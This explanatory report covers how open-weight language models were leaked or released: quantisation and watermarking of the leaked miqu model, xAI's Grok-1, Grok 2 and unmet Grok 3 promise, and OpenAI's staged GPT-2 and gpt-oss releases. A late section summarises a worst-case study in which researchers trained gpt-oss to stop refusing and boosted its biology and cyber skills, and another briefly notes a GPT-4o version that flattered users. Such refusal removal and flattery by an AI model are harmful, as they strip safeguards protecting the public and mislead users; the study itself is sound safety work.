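With 5 bits, a weight can take only 32 values. Suppose that the weights in one part of a model lie between −0.31 and 0.31. The software can divide this range into 32 levels, 0.02 apart, and number them from 0 to 31. A weight of 0.137 is closest to level 22, which is 0.13, so the file stores 22. To use the model, the software calculates −0.31 + 22 × 0.02 and gets 0.13. The error is 0.007, and no weight in this range can be off by more than 0.01. Real formats do this in small blocks and store a separate scale for each block, which makes files somewhat larger than the table suggests.

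These rounding errors do limited damage because a model adds up thousands of products at each step, and some weights round up while others round down. Suppose a step adds 8,192 weights, each multiplied by 1 or −1. If every rounding error changed the sum by 0.01 in the same direction, the total error would be about 82. If the errors instead vary randomly between −0.01 and 0.01, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.5. The correct sum would typically be about 16 if the weights are spread evenly over their range, so rounding changes it by around 3%. With only four levels, the gaps between levels are much wider, so 2-bit copies lose noticeably more quality.

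In the attribution thread, one user reported running miqu without using a graphics processor, on a server rented for \$30 a month. The model answered prompts of under 2,000 tokens in less than a minute. The full 16-bit version would have needed more than three times as much memory.

People also soon converted miqu back to 16 bits. Labonne described the result as a good unquantised version, but conversion can't restore the lost detail. In the example above, the larger format would still store 0.13, not the original 0.137. Users in the thread pointed out that the original weights would be better. Conversion is still useful because most fine-tuning software is designed for 16-bit weights. The compression therefore lowered the leaked model's quality somewhat but did not stop people from changing it.

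### What a watermark can do

Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked but did not explain how. A common way to watermark weights is to raise some slightly and lower others at secret positions, in a different pattern for each recipient. If a copy turns up in public, the developer compares those positions with its own original to identify the recipient. Because each change can go up or down, ten changes are enough to distinguish 1,024 (2^10) recipients. A developer would use many more so that the pattern remains readable after some damage. Another method is to train each copy to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt.

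A user in the attribution thread asked whether quantising the model had removed the watermark. It could have, if Mistral had marked the weights first and the changes were small. For example, adding 0.002 to a weight of 0.137 would give 0.139, and both round to 0.14. But another user replied that Mistral had given its partners a copy that was already quantised. Mistral could then have added the watermark after quantising, for example by changing a stored 22 to 23, and copying the file would preserve it. Fine-tuning or merging may still weaken a watermark, and a leaker with two customers' copies could look for the places where they differ.

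A watermark lets a developer trace a leak to a customer, though perhaps not to one person on that customer's staff. Mensch may have identified the source of the leak this way, although he did not say so. A watermark can also deter leaks if recipients know about it, but it cannot recover leaked weights or stop others from running them. Mistral's watermark did not prevent this leak, perhaps because the employee did not know about it or did not care.

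### Was miqu the Mistral Medium on sale?

Mistral had started selling Mistral Medium through its API in December 2023, without publishing the weights. Many users suspected that miqu was the same model. One bet a dollar in the attribution thread that Mistral would release Medium's 16-bit weights within a week.

Early test results encouraged the idea. The Decoder reported that miqu matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most of the community's tests, and did better than Mistral Medium in some. In one benchmark it beat every language model except OpenAI's GPT-4. VentureBeat reported that miqu's score approached GPT-4's on EQ-Bench, a test of how well models judge emotions in dialogue. These results were remarkable for a downloadable model in early 2024, when GPT-4 was the leading model.

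The scores show that miqu and Medium were about equally capable, but not that they were the same model. Two models that one company trained months apart on similar data could easily score alike. Miqu's higher scores on some tests are slight evidence against a match, since compression normally lowers a model's scores a little. But informal test results vary with prompt wording and settings, so a small lead may be chance.

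Mensch neither named Medium nor denied a connection. He called miqu an old model and said that Mistral had made good progress since. That could mean miqu was an early version of Medium that Mistral later improved, or a separate model that the company built for its first customers and then abandoned. Someone at Mistral could settle the question by comparing the two sets of weights, but outsiders never had Medium's weights and could only compare the models' answers.

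It is uncertain whether miqu was a compressed copy of the Medium on sale. If it was, Medium's weights became public about seven weeks after it went on the market. If miqu was an earlier or separate model, the original Medium's weights appear never to have become public, and the model had been closed for almost 34 months by early October 2026. It is safer to record miqu as a leaked model in its own right and treat the served version of Medium as still closed.

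### Mistral opens the Medium line

Mistral also kept later Medium models closed, including Medium 3 in May 2025 and Medium 3.1 that August. But in 2026 it openly released Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion weights and takes both text and images. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* offers the weights under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code into one* notes that this replaced the Apache 2.0 licence.

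Mistral also sells access to Medium 3.5 through an API, at \$1.50 per million input tokens and \$7.50 per million output tokens, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*. The model takes up 256 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so many customers will prefer to pay Mistral to run it.

Medium 3.5 replaced Medium 3.1 in Mistral's chat assistant, but its release did not open Medium 3.1 or the Medium model that Mistral was selling when miqu leaked. The release came more than two years after the leak, which is too late to treat the leak as its cause without other evidence.

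## xAI's Grok models: weights released and weights promised

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has promised to publish the weights of three of its models, whereas Mistral never promised to publish the Medium model it was selling when miqu leaked. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, another of his companies, acquired it in February 2026. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2 in August 2025. Musk said that Grok 3 would follow around February 2026, but its weights do not appear to be public as of early December.

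### Grok-1: the base checkpoint

xAI announced Grok-1 in early November 2023 and let a limited group of paying users of X, Musk's social network, try the chatbot. Subscribers to X's top plan got it in December. On 11 March 2024 Musk posted that xAI would open Grok that week, and on 17 March the company published a set of weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use.

xAI released the Grok-1 weights four and a half months after the preview began, but they were not the weights behind the chatbot. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes them as the raw base checkpoint from October 2023. xAI appears never to have published the tuned version that subscribers used, so the served Grok-1 is, strictly, still closed after about 37 months, although a closely related model is public.

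The released weights were probably also less precise than xAI's originals. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) gives the torrent's size as 318 gigabytes. Grok-1 has 314 billion weights, so each takes up about 8 bits (318 × 8 / 314 = 8.1). Engineers at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, confirmed that xAI had quantised them. The release also did not include the live data that the chatbot drew on, which AI News counted among the advantages of the paid version.

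Grok-1 was much harder to turn into an assistant than LLaMA, which Meta had also distributed as base checkpoints. Stanford's Alpaca team fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA for under \$100, but Grok-1 is 45 times larger. Fine-tuning a whole model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores a proposed change and some running averages alongside each one. For the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, that comes to 112 gigabytes, which fits on two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. For Grok-1 it comes to about 5,000 gigabytes, or 63 such processors. Other methods use less memory by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but the computer still has to load the entire model.

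Grok-1's base checkpoint has no refusal training, so someone who wants harmful text doesn't have to remove any. But the checkpoint is awkward to use, and a person who can't afford to fine-tune it gets less help from it than from a polished chatbot. In early 2024, the cost of running Grok-1 probably kept out more casual misusers than any safeguard did.

A regulator would have learned little about the published files from a safety test of the chatbot, or about the chatbot from a test of the files, because the files lacked the tuning that shaped the chatbot's answers. This matters when interpreting the one careful outside test of Grok-1 from that month.

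### The Vector Institute's test

Asif, Choi and colleagues ran the published Grok-1 weights at the Vector Institute and reported in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (2024) that the model needs eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. Willison had estimated 320 gigabytes, which would just hold the quantised weights but leave almost no room for the calculations.

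Grok-1 needs this much memory even though it uses only some of its weights for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of the network come in eight parallel versions, called experts, and a small routing component selects two of them for each token. Only about 79 billion weights are used per token, which reduces computation, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need a different pair.

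The model ran so slowly on xAI's basic software that Asif and colleagues tested it on only three subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. They put five solved examples before each question, which is a fair way to test a base checkpoint because the model only has to continue the pattern.

| Model | Weights | High school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts |
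|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35.6% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 38.5% | 46% | 51% |
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 39.6% | 41% | 44% |

Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options. Asif and colleagues called Grok-1's results underwhelming for a model with such heavy hardware requirements and concluded that it fell short of the best open models. The second conclusion is a little too strong. The college mathematics and global facts sets have only 100 questions each, so luck can move a score by five points, and the gaps between Grok-1 and Mixtral are five and seven points. Still, Grok-1 had no clear advantage on these subjects despite being almost seven times larger than Mixtral, so most people who wanted an open model in March 2024 had little reason to pay for the extra hardware.

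Asif and colleagues also prompted the models with opening text that tends to draw out offensive language, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. Grok-1 averaged 0.355, Mixtral 0.378, GPT-3.5 0.255 and GPT-4 0.222. They suggested that xAI might have intended Grok-1's toxicity, since it advertised Grok as having a "rebellious streak", but developers usually add a personality during tuning, and these weights were untuned. As they cautioned, later training often reduces toxicity, so the gap between Grok-1 and GPT-4 may mostly reflect the missing stage. The test is therefore useful evidence about the downloadable weights, but poor evidence about the chatbot on X.

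### Grok 2, or Grok 2.5

xAI launched Grok 2 in August 2024. When it launched Grok 3 the following February, it said it would open Grok 2 once the new model was running stably, which it expected to take a few months, according to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* told readers to expect the release "shortly". It took six months. xAI put the weights on Hugging Face on the weekend of 23 August 2025, about a year after the model's launch.

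Musk announced the Grok 2 weights under the name Grok 2.5. Ha (2025), in *Elon Musk says xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5*, quotes his post calling Grok 2.5 "our best model last year". xAI published one set of weights, but the name Grok 2.5 spread through the news coverage, so a reader could easily think that it had opened two models. xAI's *Grok 2*, the page that holds the weights, describes a model that xAI trained and used in 2024. Both the page and the licence call it Grok 2 throughout.

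Musk may have been using "2.5" for a later version of Grok 2, or he may have misremembered the name. If the released files are the August 2024 version, they were closed for a year. If they are a later update from, say, December 2024, they were closed for only eight months, and the original Grok 2 is still closed. xAI's page doesn't settle which version was released, so a year is the best estimate for Grok 2 as a product and an upper limit for these weights.

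This time xAI published a tuned model. The files take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits the model's 269.5 billion weights at 16 bits each (539 gigabytes, or 502 if a gigabyte means 2^30 bytes), so they do not look quantised, unlike Grok-1's. xAI recommends compressing the weights to 8 bits each when running the model, and splitting it across eight processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Each processor would then hold about 34 gigabytes of weights, with some memory left for the calculations.

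European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) records no base weights, training data or training code for the model, and notes that its model page explains only how to run the files. xAI released only the tuned version of Grok 2, after releasing only the base version of Grok-1, so outsiders can't compare the two versions of either model to see what the tuning did.

The licence was also stricter. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that research and non-commercial use are free, that commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and that nobody may use Grok 2 to develop or train other large AI models. Anyone who redistributes it must include the words "Powered by xAI". Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* calls the licence non-commercial, which seems too simple because the terms provide for commercial use. Tim Kellogg,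 an AI engineer whom Ha quotes, described it as custom, "with some anti-competitive terms".

These terms don't stop anyone from downloading Grok 2, but they affect who will use it. A company with lawyers will probably respect the ban on training other models, while someone planning fraud will ignore the terms. The licence therefore reduces the benefits of opening the model more than it reduces the risks.

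### The promise to open Grok 3

In the same August 2025 post, Musk said xAI would make Grok 3 open source "in about 6 months". xAI had launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and, according to Tweakers, said that training it had taken ten times as much computing power as training Grok 2.

On 8 February 2026, with the six months almost over, someone on X asked Musk whether xAI would open Grok 3. He replied "Yes". The reply only repeated his earlier pledge, although TechBriefly wrote that it fulfilled the pledge. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that the release would come soon, but Musk had given no date in his reply.

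Musk gave the third assurance under oath, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether xAI had made its own advanced versions of Grok open source. Musk answered "No, but it will", according to Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Musk finished testifying on 30 April 2026 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), and his answer is good evidence that Grok 3 was still closed two months after the date he had given.

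There is no sign of a release since then. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* describes Reddit users complaining about the delay. In July xAI did open-source Grok Build, its programming tool, and Willison found in its code remnants of a disabled function that had uploaded users' files to the company's cloud storage. *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Musk also promised that month to publish X's entire codebase, which, like the Grok Build release, does not involve a model's weights.

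xAI's own pages point the same way. Of the five repositories on xAI's GitHub page in autumn 2025, only the one for Grok-1 was for a model. By late November 2026 the company had added more software there, but the only Grok weights it was known to have published, on GitHub or Hugging Face, were those of Grok-1 and Grok 2. A quiet release is possible but unlikely, because Musk announced both earlier ones to his followers and the press covered them within a day or two.

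| Model | When Musk or xAI promised the weights | When they were due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 11 March 2024 | Within a week | xAI published the base checkpoint on 17 March 2024 |
| Grok 2 | February 2025 | Within months, once Grok 3 was stable | xAI published a tuned version in August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | August 2025 | About February 2026 | No weights found by early December 2026 |

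Grok 3 has been closed for more than 21 months, almost twice as long as Grok 2 was, and its promised release is over nine months late.

### Why xAI opened two models and not the third

According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok AI has now been open sourced*, Musk said xAI opened Grok-1 to let developers and researchers look into the model and build on it. In *Elon Musk Open-Sources Old Grok AI Model To Woo Developers*, Malik (2025) infers a similar motive for the release of Grok 2, to win developers from rivals.

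If that was the aim, it had little success. A year after the release, xAI's Hugging Face page for Grok 2 showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month and seven fine-tuned versions, and none of Hugging Face's partner hosting companies offered the model. Developers had better options. Beebom noted at the time of the release that Chinese models such as Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3.1 were already the leading open models. The poor response may have made xAI less inclined to release more weights, but nobody at the company has said so.

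Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, partly for becoming too closed, and opened Grok-1 a few weeks later. In February 2025, when every later Grok model was still closed, Futurism called his position hypocritical. xAI then opened Grok 2 in the same month that OpenAI published open-weight models. Many people connect xAI's releases with Musk's dispute with OpenAI, and the timing fits, but no public document shows that the lawsuit or OpenAI's releases influenced xAI's decisions.

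The trial is evidence against the lawsuit being the main explanation. Musk had promised to open Grok 3 before the trial, and doing so would have given him a much better answer to Savitt's question. Savitt also brought up an old email in which Musk answered "yup" to the suggestion that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced. Musk may never have believed that a developer should always publish its best models. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that a jury found he had sued too late, so the lawsuit now gives him less reason to open Grok 3.

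Another explanation is that xAI's weights became too valuable to give away. Penchan, a commentator, argues that the company used openness to attract attention when it was new and later closed its models to protect its assets. This is also inference, though the change from Apache 2.0 to a licence that bans training competing models gives it some support. But SpaceX had reached Grok 4.7 by September 2026, so customers have little reason to pay for Grok 3. Its weights would still be worth protecting if xAI had built newer models on them, because publishing the old weights would then reveal part of the current product. xAI has not given that as a reason.

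Musk's deadlines also tend to slip. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he promised to release a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, but had not done so by September. He had strong commercial reasons to meet that schedule, so a missed date doesn't prove that he changed his mind. The delay in releasing Grok 3's weights is harder to excuse. Technical problems can hold up the training of a new model, but Grok 3 was finished long ago, and xAI would only need to choose a licence, prepare the files and upload them.

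Grok 3's release may be delayed because nobody at xAI has to decide on it. The company seems to have no published policy on when it opens old models or who approves it. TechBriefly describes a pattern in which xAI opens the previous generation once the new one is stable, but that pattern rests on two releases, and if it still held, xAI should have opened Grok 3 long ago. Of the explanations on offer, the lack of a policy is the easiest to support from public evidence and requires no secret motive, though it doesn't help predict what Musk will do next.

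### Planning around a promise

People outside xAI can do little about the missed date. Musk made the Grok 3 promise in a post on X, and no customer paid for it or signed a contract that included it. At the trial, Savitt told jurors that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk's own promise about Grok 3 is on record several times, but this has not made it easier to enforce.

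Such a promise quickly loses value for someone who wants to use the weights. As an invented example, a research team would gain \$100,000 from having Grok 3 on time, and that gain halves every six months as better open models appear. If the weights arrive a year late, they are worth \$25,000 to the team. If there is only an even chance that they arrive at all, the promise is worth about \$12,500, minus whatever the team spent preparing. It would therefore be unwise to hire staff or buy processors because of a post. It makes more sense to start with a model already available and switch later if Grok 3 turns out to be better.

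A regulator, or anyone else worried about misuse, should take the same promise more seriously. Musk gave six days' notice before xAI opened Grok-1, which is very little time to test a large model for dangerous abilities. He has said repeatedly that xAI will release Grok 3's weights, so a risk assessment that assumes they will stay on the company's servers is hard to defend, even though they have so far. Any testing should happen while the model is still closed, and it should include the base checkpoint if xAI will provide access, because the company released the base checkpoint of Grok-1.

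The wording also leaves xAI a lot of freedom. Grok 3 is a family that includes a smaller "mini" model and versions tuned for reasoning, and Musk has not specified which of them he means or under what licence. xAI could publish a base checkpoint that few people can run, under a licence that bans using it to train other models, and reasonably claim to have kept its word. A more useful commitment would name the exact version, the licence and the date. Some developers have made such commitments and then released the models on time, including AlphaFold 3 and Kimi K3. A customer who depends on the weights would need those details in a contract, with a penalty if the weights don't arrive.

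## OpenAI: GPT-2 in 2019 and the open-weight models of 2025

Unlike xAI, OpenAI appears never to have published the weights of a language model that it had been selling. Its two main releases of language-model weights were GPT-2 and the gpt-oss models. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for almost nine months because people might misuse it. In August 2025 it launched gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it had trained for open release and which anyone could download from the first day.

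### GPT-2's four stages

GPT-2 continues a piece of text by predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It worried about fake news, emails impersonating other people and automated abuse on social media. It published a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

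OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them in order.

| Version (number of weights) | Released | Size compared with the full model | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | 8% | None |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 23% | About 3 months |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 50% | About 6 months |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 100% | 264 days |

Each version is a separate model, so nobody could assemble the full version from the smaller ones. The date of the last release comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

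OpenAI probably did not plan all four stages from the start. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, describes a staged release that began in February. But MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its position in May, when it started to call the process a "staged release". Readers of the February announcement could not have known whether or when the full model would come out.

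### What OpenAI checked between stages

OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted most of the discussion, and noted that the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

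This is reasonable evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about state-backed hackers, who don't plan their work on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Also, the public could only misuse the versions already released, so a lack of misuse of the 355-million-parameter version was an imperfect guide to what people might do with a model more than four times larger.

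Four outside organisations studied the larger models before their public release. OpenAI gave each partner either the model or a secure interface for generating text, under a non-commercial agreement. Partners had to report on their research every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues recognised that every extra partner made a leak more likely, a problem Meta faced with LLaMA four years later. OpenAI had only four partners, and GPT-2 does not seem to have leaked.

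Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their first experiments, a person picked out the most readable stories. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was about 75%, statistically similar to that for real New York Times articles. OpenAI also reported that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for the newspaper's.

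Kreps and McCain then removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and a program stripped out stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, which gave a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. All the stories continued the first sentence of the same article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, so the scores may not apply to other subjects. Readers often noticed mistakes and explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written the story.

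The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. The models produced text that mostly kept to the ideology of their training material. An existing detector missed most of this text, although it almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated.

OpenAI built a detector that was about 95% accurate on a test where half the texts came from the full GPT-2. This is too low for moderating a website. Suppose machines wrote 1% of a million posts, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine-written posts. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts are false alarms. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, it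 would wrongly flag only 990 human posts in this example.

These results showed that readers believed the stories, extremists could adapt the model, and detection was unreliable. The case for releasing the full model therefore depended more on how little it added to what people already had.

### The replication of August 2019

When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, it wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a model as large as the full version, but a group at Brown University did so later that month.

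In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had built their own 1.5-billion-weight model. The students adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI had not released its full training data, so they followed its method of collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The cloud computing would have cost about \$50,000, but Google supplied it through a research programme. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tested.

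Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding GPT-2 could work only if the model was hard to replicate, and that many others could replicate it as they had. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting generated text, so publishing one would help defenders.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish his version, but changed his mind in June after talking to researchers. His decision had little lasting effect, because a model of this kind becomes public if even one group publishes it. As with leaks of gated weights, the risk grows with the number of groups involved. If five groups can build a model and each has, say, an independent 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 67%.

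OpenAI still kept its own GPT-2 weights private, but the Brown model removed most of the safety benefit of doing so, because anyone who wanted a text generator of that size could download one. Withholding the weights probably had more effect before August, because a would-be misuser would then have had to find the money and skill to train a replacement.

### Why OpenAI released the full model

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 about two and a half months after the 774-million-parameter version. Solaiman and colleagues gave as reasons that they had seen little sign of planned misuse and that people were using the smaller versions to correct grammar, complete code and write fiction. They also accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could replicate the model. Salesforce had by then released CTRL, a slightly larger language model, but OpenAI said it had continued its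 staged release to give other developers a complete example.

OpenAI was also more willing to release the full model because its credibility score was only 0.19 points higher than that of the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released in August. But the increase over the 355-million-parameter version was 0.84 points. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases that it would have rejected as a single step.

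People disagreed about whether the delay was sensible. In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that developers needed to get used to considering misuse before publishing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described the delay as an attempt to allow time for testing and for society to adapt. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2, and the paper proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access in future staged releases, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported unwelcome findings.

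### The API-only years

OpenAI launched GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, without publishing the weights. It wanted income to pay for its research, and it argued that an API would let it respond to misuse and adjust access later. GPT-4 followed in 2023, and both models are still closed.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had not released an open model since GPT-2, which is true only of its language models. The company had published the weights of other models, including the speech-to-text model Whisper in 2022.

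In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. Two months later OpenAI announced plans for an open language model. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, promised the model "in the coming months" and explained that customers wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

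### Two delays and a launch

OpenAI postponed the release twice. In June Altman announced that it would come later in the summer. He said the researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait, so this delay was apparently meant to improve the product. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again, this time so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He noted that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

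OpenAI published the two models on 5 August 2025, about four months after announcing its plan. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, as xAI had for Grok-1.

According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The smaller model has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models like Grok-1, but they are much easier to run. The larger fits on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have. OpenAI made this possible by storing most of the weights at about 4 bits each. The larger model's weights would take up 58 gigabytes at 4 bits each, compared with 234 at 16 bits.

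OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, one of its small closed models, on the main reasoning tests, and that gpt-oss-20b was comparable to o3-mini. Whether these claims hold depends on how long a user lets the models reason before answering. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for three levels of reasoning effort, and the scores for the lowest and highest levels are below.

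| Test | gpt-oss-120b, low effort | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 50.4% | 92.5% | 37.1% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions, no tools) | 67.1% | 80.1% | 56.8% | 71.5% |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult health conversations) | 22.8% | 30.0% | 9.0% | 10.8% |

With enough reasoning, the smaller model almost matches the larger one at mathematics, but it is much weaker on health. A few reasoning tests therefore aren't enough to show that either model is a general replacement for a closed one.

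There is direct evidence that gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, despite their similar scores. During the first stage of training, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. Publishing gpt-oss therefore didn't open o4-mini or any other model that OpenAI had been serving.

OpenAI also withheld much of what someone would need to rebuild the models. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the Apache licence covers only the weights. Hannaneh Hajishirzi of Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its training data, told TechTarget that OpenAI should release its data and full training recipe, although she understood why it might not want to.

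### The worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers asked how dangerous the model could become if a capable attacker trained it further. Developers had usually tested whether the released version of an open model refused harmful requests, but those tests give little indication of what the model can do once someone removes the refusals.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar computing budget but could not train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at cybersecurity. They did not publish the altered weights.

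The main comparison was with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" risk level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

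The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

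Wallace and colleagues conclude that the altered model was less capable than o3, but their SecureBio results don't support this for biology. This affects the safety margin more than the decision, because a model that matches o3 is still below High if OpenAI judged o3 correctly. It does leave less room for error in that judgment than a weaker model would.

In the cybersecurity tests, extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated networks, where a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

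The comparison with other open models mattered because attackers could already use them. The altered gpt-oss generally outperformed them at biology. The version OpenAI released was less of an advance, since another open model already did about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

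OpenAI's researchers did not give the competing models the same extra training. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them and so made the release look riskier than it was. Other limits could have hidden risk. The training data was fairly small, the model had only basic tools, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Nobody tried putting back the biology material OpenAI had filtered out. The researchers also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, though the outside tests are a partial check on that.

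The study set a higher standard than testing refusals alone, and Meta later ran its own release test for Muse Spark. But OpenAI can't reuse the result for newer models. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous levels even if each added little to the last. The GPT-2 credibility comparison has the same weakness. In 2025 they rated every model they tested well below High in cybersecurity. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's closed model GPT-6 Astra was at the higher "Critical" level.

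### Calls to open GPT-4o

Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm style and complained, so OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. It removed the model again in February 2026. Some people campaigning to keep it asked OpenAI to publish the weights so that the company could no longer take it away.

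OpenAI responded to the complaints about access but does not appear to have agreed to open the model. Altman had written in April 2025, when OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT, that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive to give to historians one day. Giving historians a private copy would preserve the weights without making GPT-4 an open model.

GPT-4o is weaker than gpt-oss-120b at scientific reasoning, so publishing it would probably add little to the biological risks that Wallace and colleagues studied. A stronger objection is that GPT-4o can produce speech, and people running private copies could remove the limits on imitating voices. Another is that OpenAI changed the model several times and would have to choose which version to publish. The version that a user misses most might be one that flattered people too much, a problem OpenAI corrected in April 2025 but could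 not correct in a published model.

### No sign of a successor in 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to check content against a written policy. It does not appear to have released a new general-purpose open model since. *Release*, OpenAI's list of launches, has nine entries from 9 July to 4 November 2026, 15 months after gpt-oss came out. They include GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra. None mentions open weights, though the list might omit a small specialised model.

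## Meta's Muse Spark: closed in April 2026, open in October 2026

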